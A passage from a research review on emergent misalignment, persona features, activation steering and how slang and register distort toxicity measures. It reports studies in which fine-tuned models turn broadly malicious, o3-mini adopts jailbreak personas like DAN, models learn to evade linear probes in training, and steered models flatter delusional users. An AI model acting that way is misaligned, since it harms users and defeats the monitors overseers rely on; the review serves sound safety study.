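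Li, Dai and colleagues also reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the model's activations from before the bad training to measure how far each of 822 chat prompts was from the training examples. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to get more evil answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but weaker evidence against persona features, which can be active to different degrees on different prompts. For example, a villain persona that contributed 40% to answers on medical questions and 5% to answers on poetry would produce the same correlation.

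The toxic persona isn't always consistent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. People who do harm often think well of themselves, so this doesn't rule out a persona, but it does mean that talking about a single toxic persona is a simplification. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also partly breaks the model's representation of personas, in addition to shifting weight between them.

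### Whether pretraining formed the features

OpenAI and Vetter et al. both say that the models acquired their persona features in pretraining. How well their evidence supports this depends on which version of the model each autoencoder was trained on.

| Model | Version used to train the autoencoder | Text it read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Base | Pretraining documents |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction-tuned | About 70% pretraining text, 30% chats, 0.5% misaligned examples |
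| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | Not stated by Vetter and colleagues | Not stated by Vetter and colleagues |

The details for Llama and Qwen come from *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025), whose autoencoders Vetter and colleagues used. These features existed before the bad-advice training, but the models had already been through ordinary post-training, which could have created or altered them. Their response to web pages is little evidence that they formed in pretraining, because a feature formed in post-training would also respond to pages that fit it. The million pages are also a substitute for the models' actual pretraining data, which the companies have not published. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is a correlation and does not show that the models learned anything from these pages.

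Gemma 3's strongest feature illustrates the problem. It activates when users try to talk an assistant into being evil, a situation that was rare in writing before chatbots existed. Google may have created the feature while training Gemma to refuse such requests. But the web pages that activate it most are profiles of villains, so it could equally be a villain feature from pretraining that post-training connected to jailbreaks. The base version of Gemma 3 is public, and steering it along the same direction would help decide between these explanations.

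GPT-4o gives better evidence of reuse. Its autoencoder was trained only on the base model's activations, so feature 10 is a direction that the base model already had. Adding it to the chat model's activations produces malice, and subtracting it in the fine-tuned copies reduces malice, which is close to what reuse predicts. The match isn't perfect, since OpenAI reports that the subtraction almost eliminated misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code but not after fine-tuning on bad legal advice. In the chat model, feature 10 is also most active on jailbreaks that ask for an unrestricted character. The base model's training data may have included web text about such jailbreaks, just as the data for Claude's base model evidently included text about assistants. The feature could therefore have formed in pretraining without being learned from human villains.

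Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, avoided the question of checkpoints by starting from pretraining. They used 17 of the snapshots that OLMo-3-7B's developers released from throughout its training. At each snapshot, the model continued descriptions of a man called Alex, who was evil in some versions and harmless in others. The difference in average activations between the two kinds of description gave an "evil" vector, and the same method gave vectors for rude, flattering and humorous characters.

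The evil and rude vectors already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but before that point the model could not write well enough for the method to work. Adding vectors from these early snapshots to the finished assistant made it more evil or rude, so post-training had not replaced the directions. The directions still moved a good deal during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. The evil and rude vectors moved in parallel, which suggests that the model represents malice and rudeness in related ways.

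Post-training made the assistant harder to steer. Fine-tuning on sample answers weakened the effect of the rude vector, and DPO weakened the effect of the evil vector. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the assistant, so early directions don't always stay usable. The study only added vectors to ordinary assistants. Nobody has yet taken a vector from an early snapshot and subtracted it from an emergently misaligned model.

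### The behavioural case for reuse

Two other OpenAI experiments, neither of which used an autoencoder, also support the idea that fine-tuning reuses an existing persona. In the first, Wang and colleagues repeated the bad-advice training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the normal version, so the toxic persona doesn't have to come from safety training, for instance from seeing the requests a model should refuse. However, this version was not a base model. OpenAI had trained it to answer everything, including requests for cruel insults, and 7% of its answers already counted as misaligned before the experiment.

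The second experiment used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned here too. Reinforcement learning gives the model no answers to copy, only a single score for each answer it writes, so the model must already have been able to produce the misaligned behavior. This is less clear in ordinary fine-tuning, where the training answers might contain hidden malice because a model instructed to give bad advice wrote them. In its reasoning, o3-mini sometimes named the persona it was adopting, such as a "bad boy persona", or AntiGPT and DAN, two characters from well-known jailbreaks.

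This is probably the best behavioural evidence for reuse, but it shows only that the persona existed before the reinforcement learning. DAN is a character from the chatbot era, and o3-mini could have learned it from web text or during post-training.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a pretrained model's activations on a prompt can predict how aligned its answer will be after narrow fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues measured distances in models that were already instruction-tuned, so this result extends their finding back to pretraining. The effects of bad fine-tuning seem to follow patterns that existed in the model before any post-training.

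### The assistant as another character

If villainous personas come from pretraining, the helpful assistant may too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models answer the same set of questions while playing each of 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and tricksters. They averaged the activations for each character and applied PCA to the averages. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble the default assistant. When they did the same with personality traits, "calm" and "methodical" were at the assistant's end and "flippant" and "bitter" were at the other.

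Of the three models, only Gemma 2 27B had a public base version. Lu and colleagues gave this base model the answers that the tuned model had written and found nearly identical components in both. Because both models processed the same answers, part of that agreement reflects differences between the answers themselves, as with Hollowell's emotion stories. The result shows that the base model can distinguish the characters, but not that it would write as them in the same way.

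A steering test is more informative. The team took the direction that runs from the average character to the assistant in tuned models, and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When completing openings such as "My job is to", the base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about religious callings. The assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and to acquire the idea of being an AI later.

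On this view, bad fine-tuning moves a model from one learned character towards others. Distance from the assistant does not itself make those characters toxic, however. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B to play various roles, then made a harmful request. The model complied more often in roles further from the assistant, but the correlation was moderate. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the model complied more often as the demon.

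Stories about dangerous AI do not seem to be the only source of the villains. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models on different mixtures of text about AI, then fine-tuned each on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently protected against it. Even the mixture with most text about AI filtered out still contained abusers, satirists and villains in fiction, which feature 10 and the sarcasm features respond to. A direct test of reuse would be to filter those out of pretraining instead, though O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about propensities suggests that this would be hard.

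## Slang and swearing without harmful content

Vetter and colleagues found that strengthening a feature for informal writing can make Gemma 3 misaligned. Training an assistant to chat casually could also make it more hostile if informality and hostility share a direction. If their directions are separate, researchers may be mistaking some slang for toxicity.

### Slang features in a tuned model

A feature that responds to "homie" may track only that word, not the slang register. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) avoided this problem by using only words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick". For example, "fire" is literal when it refers to a big fire in London, but slang when a movie is described as "straight fire". They collected 8,621 uses of such words in English, Hebrew and Russian from sources such as film subtitles, forums and social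 media. GPT-4o-mini labelled the unlabelled uses, and manual checks found that at least 92% of those it labelled as slang were slang.

The model was Gemma 2 9B in its instruction-tuned version. Kialy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to read its activations at the ambiguous word itself. For each feature *i*, they calculated

Δᵢ = (share of slang uses that activate *i*) − (share of literal uses that activate *i*)

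For example, one feature in layer 20 was active on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones, a difference of 52.1 percentage points. They listed the 100 features with the largest differences in each language, and ten features in layer 20 were on all three lists. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap of ten. However, most of the slang features were specific to one language, with 210 appearing on only one list.

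The shared features look more friendly than hostile. The two strongest promote words such as "dudes", "homie", "vibes", "swag" and "awesome". Some of the others promote swear words, and about half promote words with no recognisable theme.

To test whether these features affect the output, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten directions into one steering vector. They added it at several strengths while Gemma completed 20 openings in nine languages, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In the six languages that had not been used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic, average formality fell from 0.55 with the strongest formal steering to 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. In a separate test in English, it fell from 0.62 to 0.17, while vectors made from random features left it at about 0.43. Gemma continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot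 of fun. I met some interesting people" under formal steering and "LIT last night!" under informal steering.

The English result is more reliable than those for distant languages. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.77 in English but only 0.37 in Russian, and no human rated the Amharic or Georgian text. About 10% of all completions switched language, mostly to English.

The ten features are only loosely aligned with each other. Their average cosine similarity is 0.152, which is about eight times their typical overlap with random features but still low. By a rough calculation, the steering vector has an average similarity of 0.49 with the ten features that make it up, compared with 0.32 if those features were perpendicular.

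In the published examples, informal steering made Gemma's text enthusiastic. It continued "In my opinion, the movie was" with "so good" in English and with slang for "awesome" in Russian. This suggests that Gemma can write more slang without writing more insults, but a few examples are weak evidence, and the ratings covered formality, not toxicity. Kialy and colleagues concede that the slang and literal uses of a word can differ in feeling and social attitude as well as register. Their vector may therefore partly represent enthusiasm.

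The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether the features came from pretraining or later tuning. Pretraining is the more likely source, since the examples used to train assistants probably contain little slang, especially in Georgian. Hollowell also found that tuning hardly changed the arrangement of emotion vectors in the same model. But Google trained Gemma to write in a fairly formal style, which could have increased the contrast between formal and informal text. The base version is public, so anyone could check by running the same sentences through it.

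### Fine-tuning on swearing

Swearing is closer to hostility than most slang is, and post-training also discourages it. Hunter (2025), in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, noticed that chat models would not swear without a direct instruction, even when imitating a sailor or a drill sergeant. Swearing therefore allows a clean test of emergent misalignment, because it breaks a rule of post-training without harming anybody.

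Hunter picked random Wikipedia article titles and had a model write a factual answer about each. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened the rewrites and rejected any with hostility towards the reader, derogatory remarks about peoples or places, or invented facts. About 2,000 passed. Hunter fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on them and another on the original clean answers, then gave both the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to test the insecure-code models.

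The copy that learned to swear became rude but mostly remained helpful. When a user was bored, it swore at them and asked what was boring so that it could help. It often proposed left-wing policies, such as a global minimum wage, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. When offered a wish, it asked in one answer for the complete FBI file on the rock band The Doors, and in another it demanded help finding a woman who had left and described her in degrading sexual terms. Hunter thinks that even the harmful answers resemble those of a real unpleasant person more than those of the cartoonish villain that other bad datasets produce. Some answers were also less coherent than before.

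Measuring the misalignment was difficult. The usual method has a language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values. The first judge gave 10 points to a vulgar but harmless description of the seed vault on Svalbard. Hunter switched to another judge and instructed it not to count profanity as misalignment. It still marked down crude answers, but less severely.

Hunter then read the 75 answers with the lowest ratings and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 selfish but not malicious. The remaining 63, or 84%, were neither. Some of Hunter's relatives spot-checked ten of these decisions. The copy trained on clean answers produced no malicious answers, so the swearing data probably caused some malice, though far less than the judge's scores indicated. Because the 75 answers were the worst-rated ones, 10 out of 75 is not a misalignment rate and can't be compared with the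 rates from other experiments.

The result is some evidence for reuse. The screening removed rewrites that insulted the reader, yet the model still insulted users, so it had probably learned before this training that people who swear constantly are often rude. If the model is seen as a mixture of writers, the training raised the share of writers who swear constantly, which also made rude replies more likely. However, Hunter checked only 30 of the accepted answers by hand, and the rest may have contained some hostility.

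Hunter also suggests a simpler mechanism: the training only makes swear words more likely, and each swear word then makes rough text more likely to follow. To test this, one could cut off the swearing model's answers after the first swear word and let the original Llama continue. If it became equally rude, the fine-tuning taught only swearing. Both mechanisms require an association that predates the fine-tuning. Because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a tuned model, the experiment doesn't show that this association came from pretraining, although web text contains far more swearing than a typical post-training dataset.

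Hunter's model swears a great deal with little cruelty. OpenAI's toxic persona feature, by contrast, responds most to cruel speech with hardly any swearing, so a model can evidently represent cruelty without coarse language.

### The angle between swearing and bad advice

In a later draft, posted under the name Megasilverfist, Hunter compared the direction for swearing with those for other kinds of misalignment. Hunter extracted a steering vector from each of six fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two copies had been trained by different researchers to give bad medical advice. Of the other four, one had learned to give risky financial advice, one to encourage dangerous sports, one to swear and one to behave maliciously.

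| Pair of vectors | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Medical advice, two separate projects | 0.853 |
| Financial advice and sports | 0.746 |
| Swearing and malicious behaviour | 0.412 |
| Medical advice and malicious behaviour | −0.081 |
| Medical advice and swearing | −0.235 |

Hunter concludes that swearing and bad medical advice involve separate mechanisms. In the draft, Hunter compares the medical vectors with those for swearing and malicious behaviour taken together, and reports an angle of 100.2 degrees (90 would be perpendicular) and a shared variance of 5.6%. The result for swearing alone is nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of −0.235, which corresponds to an angle of 103.6 degrees and a shared variance of 5.5%.

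The draft calls the vectors "nearly orthogonal", which is slightly misleading. Random directions in Llama's activation space would have a similarity much closer to 0 than −0.235, so the vectors point in somewhat opposite directions. This may be because bad medical advice usually has a calm, professional tone. A vector extracted from it could easily point away from swearing, even if the two have something in common morally.

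The similarity of 0.412 between swearing and malicious behaviour is more relevant to bundling, and suggests that the two overlap but are far from identical. Part of that overlap could be an artefact, because Hunter trained both models and may have used similar data and settings.

There are several reasons to treat these numbers as provisional:

- Hunter took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and those layers differed slightly between models. Vectors from different layers can look less similar than they are.
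- In comments on *megasilverfist's shortform*, Hunter says that every result except the medical one comes from a single training run. Hunter also took a version of the draft down to revise it.
- The draft contradicts itself. It reports a dominant shared component that explains 60–80% of the similarity between the vectors, but concludes that no shared mechanism exists.
- Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion, including those behind *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, who found that different fine-tuned models converge on one direction for general misalignment.

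The draft also reports that steering with Hunter's two vectors was 57–64% effective at making another group's models misaligned, while that group's vectors were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. Hunter suggests that failures of persona may be more fundamental than failures of content. The difference could also come from how the judge scores swearing. The swearing vector presumably makes a model swear, and the draft measures misalignment with the same procedure that had marked down harmless swearing. Until someone scores the steered answers by hand, we can't infer much about malice from the difference.

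A more informative control in the draft is a copy of Llama that Hunter fine-tuned on answers in African American English and treats as an aligned model. Evidently, a style far from the assistant's usual one is not enough to make a model malicious. However, all of these vectors come from tuned models, and Hunter leaves steering tests on base models to future work.

### How register gets into a toxicity score

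The automatic classifiers that most toxicity research relies on have a weakness similar to that of Hunter's judge. It shows most clearly with African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Its speakers may leave out "is", for example, which has nothing to do with rudeness.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that toxicity classifiers can mislabel harmless language. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used hate-speech datasets and found that they labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Part of the error came from the human raters, who called fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect. Thomas Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of the five Twitter datasets they tested. In 2021,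 another team used a popular toxicity service to score tweets by well-known drag queens and white nationalists, and it rated many of the drag queens as more toxic. Drag queens often trade friendly mock insults, and white nationalists can express contempt in polite language.

Language models that act as judges are also less accurate on dialect. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) used a rule-based program to convert statements from the ToxiGen dataset into ten varieties of English. They then asked language models to rate the toxicity of each version and compared the answers with human ratings of the originals. On a three-level toxicity scale, Aya-23 agreed with the humans on 61.2% of the statements in standard English and 57.1% in African American English, while a Mistral model agreed on 63.5% and 59.4%. Agreement also fell for other varieties, such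 as Hong Kong English. These figures don't show whether the judges were too harsh or too lenient.

Biased labels are not the only way for register to get into a toxicity direction. Suppose that hostility adds a vector *a* to a text's activation and informality adds another vector *r*. If a share *p* of the toxic examples and a share *q* of the clean examples are informal, the difference of means is

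*d* = *a* + (*p* − *q*) *r*

The direction includes some register whenever the toxic examples are more informal than the clean ones, even if every label is correct. Suppose abuse adds *a* = (1, 0) to a comment's representation and informality adds *r* = (0, 2), and that 80% of the toxic examples and 30% of the clean ones are informal. The difference between the two averages is then *d* = (1, 1). A friendly informal comment at (0, 2) scores 2 along this direction, while a hateful formal one at (1, 0) scores 1. The midpoint between the average toxic and clean scores is 1.6, so using it as the threshold misclassifies both comments. Raters who mistake harmless dialect for abuse make the problem worse by increasing the share of informal comments among the toxic examples.

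Researchers could make the formula's register term disappear by adding polite hatred to the toxic examples and friendly swearing to the clean ones until *p* equals *q*. Kialy and colleagues did something similar with vocabulary by using the same words in both of their sets.

Language models clearly represent this kind of variation. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026; not the Yang who studied DPO) tested nine instruction-tuned models on the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English. A linear probe on the activations just before the answer identified the dialect with at least 99% accuracy in every model. The problems had the same content in both dialects, so subject matter can't explain this.

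Yang also tested nine base models and found that all of them predicted the African American English versions less well. Their loss was 0.56 higher per token on average, so they gave the correct next token about 43% less probability. The gap is therefore already present after pretraining, before any training on raters' preferences.

These results weaken some of the evidence from the toxicity studies. Abuse and coarse language often occur together in the Jigsaw comments, so part of what DPO suppressed in GPT-2 may have been a coarse style rather than abuse. A simple check would be to extract a slang direction and a toxicity direction from the same base model and measure their overlap. If the overlap were large, researchers could remove the slang direction first and then test how well the toxicity direction still controlled insults.

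### Tuned models write more formally

If classifiers mistake informal text for toxic text, post-training that makes a model's output more formal will make it appear less toxic, even if it is just as hostile. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) studied how post-training changes register by giving models the first 500 words of published English texts and comparing their continuations with the real ones.

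Milička and colleagues used six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. The first runs from "involved" prose, typical of personal letters, to "informational" prose, typical of academic articles. Involved prose has shorter words and more uses of "you", present-tense verbs, and verbs such as "assume" and "believe". Human texts also change in style between their first and second parts, so the researchers measured each model's shift relative to that normal difference.

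Most models moved towards informational prose. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 stayed closest to the human style overall, and its shift was about as large as the normal change within a human text. The tuned version lost the style of some texts completely. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, although it shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. It is a useful comparison because it predates the spread of chatbot text, which may have influenced Llama's base version.

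The base and tuned models received different prompts. Milička and colleagues had to tell the tuned models to continue the text "in the same manner and style", because without instructions they tended to summarise or review it. If anything, this instruction should have helped them keep the style. GPT-3.5's style shifted considerably when it received the long system prompt of ChatGPT instead of a short one, so some of the change comes from the assistant role and depends on the prompt. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the collections of generated text used in the comparison, adds that each model has its own pattern of shifts and that there is no single "AI language".

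*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds the same tendency using a different method. It compares how models write in different settings, using measures such as word length and the share of words with Latin roots. The models' language was most formal in a school setting and least formal in a video blog, but it was also rather formal in a neutral setting.

One possible cause is the reward model, a network that scores answers as a substitute for human preferences during reinforcement learning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to convert the texts into African American English. After the conversion, all 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer, by 4 points on average. Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model gave higher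 scores to answers in mainstream English. Training an assistant on such scores would teach it to reply in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in.

Clumsy conversions may explain part of this penalty. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, such as tweets paired with a mainstream English version. Six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Several of the nine were trained with DPO, and their scores measure how much DPO raised a text's probability, so DPO had apparently raised the probability of the dialect texts more. This test used no prompts, which makes it less like real training than the other test.

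Yang found similarly mixed results in ten reward models, which favoured standard English on programming problems and African American English on logic and planning problems. All the effects were small. Reward models therefore look too inconsistent to explain the whole move towards formal prose. The sample answers used in fine-tuning are another likely cause, since most are probably in careful standard English.

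Some of the drop in toxicity after tuning may therefore reflect a shift to more formal language. Hawkins and colleagues found a steep drop in Gemma-2-2B that is probably too large for formality alone to explain, but nobody has measured how much formality contributes. Raters familiar with the dialects could score a sample of the texts separately for hostility and formality.

The same doubt applies to increases in toxicity, such as the one Kini and colleagues found after reinforcement learning for reasoning. If that training mostly makes the models' language more casual, their toxicity scores would rise without any new hostility. The swearing Vals AI found in recent models' reasoning would fit this explanation, since most of it wasn't aimed at anyone.

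## Steering away from offensive output

If a base model already has directions for mood and abuse, a developer should be able to change its tone without training it further. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tried steering the smallest GPT-2 with its weights fixed. For each of several hundred sentences, they used gradient descent to search for a vector that, when added to the activations, made the model write exactly that sentence. This worked almost perfectly at layer 6 or 7 of 12 but mostly failed just before the output. Success with single sentences reveals little about sentiment, because a vector of 768 freely chosen numbers can hold a lot of information about one sentence.

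Their next test is more informative. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, and used the difference between the two averages to change the vector *z* of a new sentence:

*z*′ = *z* + λ × (mean of the positive vectors − mean of the negative vectors)

At a steering strength of λ = 1, the model left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, but at λ = 1.5 it described the desserts as "very tasty". Turning praise into complaint worked less well. At λ = 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became a loop about bitter taste, and only at λ = 2 did it become "the taste is unpleasant." High strengths often made the model repeat itself.

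The "Love" minus "Hate" method of Turner and colleagues needs only two prompts and no search. They tested this kind of steering on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It lowered the average toxicity of OPT, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, by 16%, from 0.134 to 0.112. The text also became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell by only 5%, from 0.114 to 0.108. Using a prompt to control OPT, rather than steering it, raised its toxicity to 0.200, perhaps because a base model continues a prompt instead of obeying it.

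Steering towards a topic was much easier. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. These experiments show that base models can be steered, but the early method reduced toxicity only weakly.

### Steering only where it is needed

Constant steering also changes text that needed no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) shows this with bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Without steering, a model continued the opening "Once upon a time" with an old man who lived in a forest. When steered away from bananas, it continued the same opening with a sentence about programming.

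Their method, DSAS, sets the strength separately for each token. Applied to simple steering, it changes the activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *g*(*h*) × α*u*, where *g*(*h*) = σ(θ · *h* + *b*)

The gate *g* is a probe that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic. It has weights θ and offset *b*, and the logistic function σ keeps its value between 0 and 1. If α is −4, a token with a gate value of 0.95 moves by −3.8 along the toxic direction, and one with 0.05 moves by −0.2. With the gate, the model continued "Once upon a time" as a fairy tale, even at twice the overall strength.

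Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a gate for each layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Because so few examples make a probe unreliable, they first reduced the activations to five PCA components. They ran each method at many strengths. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%.

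| Model | Unsteered | Constant steering | Steering with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate helped in all three models, though in Gemma constant steering had already achieved most of the reduction in offensive output. Training a gate together with a more elaborate steering method lowered Gemma's rate to 0.9%.

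*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which coordinates of the activation to change. It shifts a coordinate only if its values clearly differ between toxic and harmless examples, and only while its current value fits the toxic examples better. In Gemma 3 4B, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.5% with DSAS and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together, under a similar limit on damage. The improvement was smaller in Qwen 3 1.7B, where the corresponding rates were 6.4%, 4.1% and 2.3%. All these results are slightly better than a developer could expect, because they use the best strength from a range, while a developer has to choose one before seeing the outcome.

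A gate can also make the same mistakes as any other toxicity probe, such as reacting to friendly swearing and missing polite contempt. Thirty-two sentences of each kind are too few to rule this out.

### Training against a probe

Developers have to apply steering whenever the model is in use. They could instead change the model permanently by training it on a probe's output, but the model may learn to produce offensive text that the probe doesn't detect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

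Wehner and Fritz found that training the base version of Gemma 3 1B against probes didn't ruin the probes. When a probe chose the preferred replies for DPO, the probes used in training still had an AUC of at least 0.977 afterwards. Probes not used in training scored at least 0.938, clearly better than after DPO on pairs chosen by an ordinary text classifier.

One likely reason is that the probe in this set-up only ranks finished replies. DPO then makes some replies more likely than others, but it doesn't directly reward the model for changing its activations to lower the probe's score. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO even helps keep the distinction clear, since training requires the model to separate the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

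They also tried a more direct method. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added the probe's verdict to the loss:

loss = (error in predicting the text) + λ × (probability of toxicity according to the probe)

Here the model can lower its loss by moving its activations away from whatever the probe detects. Ordinary fine-tuning on the comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. The test had 100 prompts, so the difference was about three replies and could be chance. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty. A newly trained probe reached 0.973, so the penalty had apparently moved the activations slightly away from the old direction without making toxicity harder for a new probe to detect.

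Heavier training may weaken probes more. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, while some other probe designs kept working. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic processing or only kept it out of the replies. Their data would look the same if DPO had only bypassed that processing, as Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2.

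### When steering fails

Steering can improve a model's average result while making many individual results worse. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its behaviour and opinions. On about a third of the questions, steering moved the model away from the answer that fitted the intended behaviour. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

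Braun and colleagues found that steering worked worse when the differences between paired examples pointed in many directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped. The wording of the training prompts mattered less. Seven types of prompt produced steering vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, turned this into a check that developers can run before steering. They compared several measures in six instruction-tuned models and found that the signal-to-noise ratio was the best predictor of success:

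SNR = (squared length of *d*) / (variance of the positive examples + variance of the negative examples)

Here *d* is the difference of means, and the variance is the average squared distance of a group's texts from their mean. In the toy example from the first section, *d* = (3, 4), so its squared length is 25. Each group has a variance of 2, so the SNR is 25/4, or 6.25. If the texts in each group lay twice as far from their mean, the SNR would fall to 25/16, or about 1.6, even though *d* would not change.

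Across 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, the correlation between the SNR and the effect of steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. In artificial data with a known true direction, a high SNR mostly meant that the difference of means had found that direction, and the SNR was unrelated to the largest overlap between any two features. This suggests another explanation for the Harvard team's steering results, which is that toxic pretraining text made the toxicity direction easier to find rather than less entangled.

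Even a clearly separated quality can be hard to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the "logit lens" to measure how often the right answer ranked first at each layer. This method turns an earlier layer's activation directly into a prediction, as if it came from the last layer. Across 24 sets of simple concepts, the highest score at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

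The logit lens sometimes missed information that was present in another form. On questions such as "Which country is Paris the capital of?", a small trained network, or probe, could recover every answer from Gemma 2 2B's activations, while the logit lens got at most 28% right. The probe could already read such facts in the middle layers, but steering there had no effect on them. A probe can therefore detect something that a simple steering vector cannot change. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly attributes steering failures to approximating behaviours with a straight line when models often represent them in a more complicated way.

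All these tests used multiple-choice questions or one-word answers, so applying their results to insults is partly guesswork. Lee and colleagues projected toxicity directions onto the model's vocabulary and found that they promote swear words, so steering should control swearing fairly well. Contempt expressed in ordinary words has no distinctive vocabulary and may be harder to steer.

### Side effects

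Steering that works can still change other behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three instruction-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, invent fewer facts or show less social bias. They also measured behaviours they had not targeted. They summarised the side effects as the root mean square of the changes, which gives extra weight to large ones. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, the result is √(400/4), or 10 points.

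Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, were among the most affected, with scores worsening by up to 76%. Reasoning hardly changed. Some side effects also differed between models. Steering towards harmful compliance made Llama 3.1 8B much worse at rejecting toxic statements about social groups, but had almost no such effect on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only on prompts that resembled the target. This usually reduced the side effects, but when they steered Llama to contradict its source texts less often, it became more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Selective steering also worked poorly against bias, probably because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary ones. Selective steering against toxicity may similarly miss politely worded abuse.

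An example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a side effect of steering can be as bad as the original problem. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely attributed the apparent predictions to coincidence and suggested that the user test them by painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. The team then steered the model with vectors a tenth as long as a typical activation.

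| Steering | Reply |
|---|---|
| Less "calm" | Swore at the user, told them they were having a breakdown and ordered them in capitals to see a psychiatrist |
| More "loving" | Called the paintings a "profound gift" and asked what the user would love to paint next |
| Less "loving" | Rejected the belief more bluntly than usual, without abuse |

These are single replies, but the team found the same trade-off across a set of similar prompts. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude agree too readily, and subtracting them made it harsher. A developer who adds "calm" to stop the swearing may therefore get an assistant that goes along with delusions.

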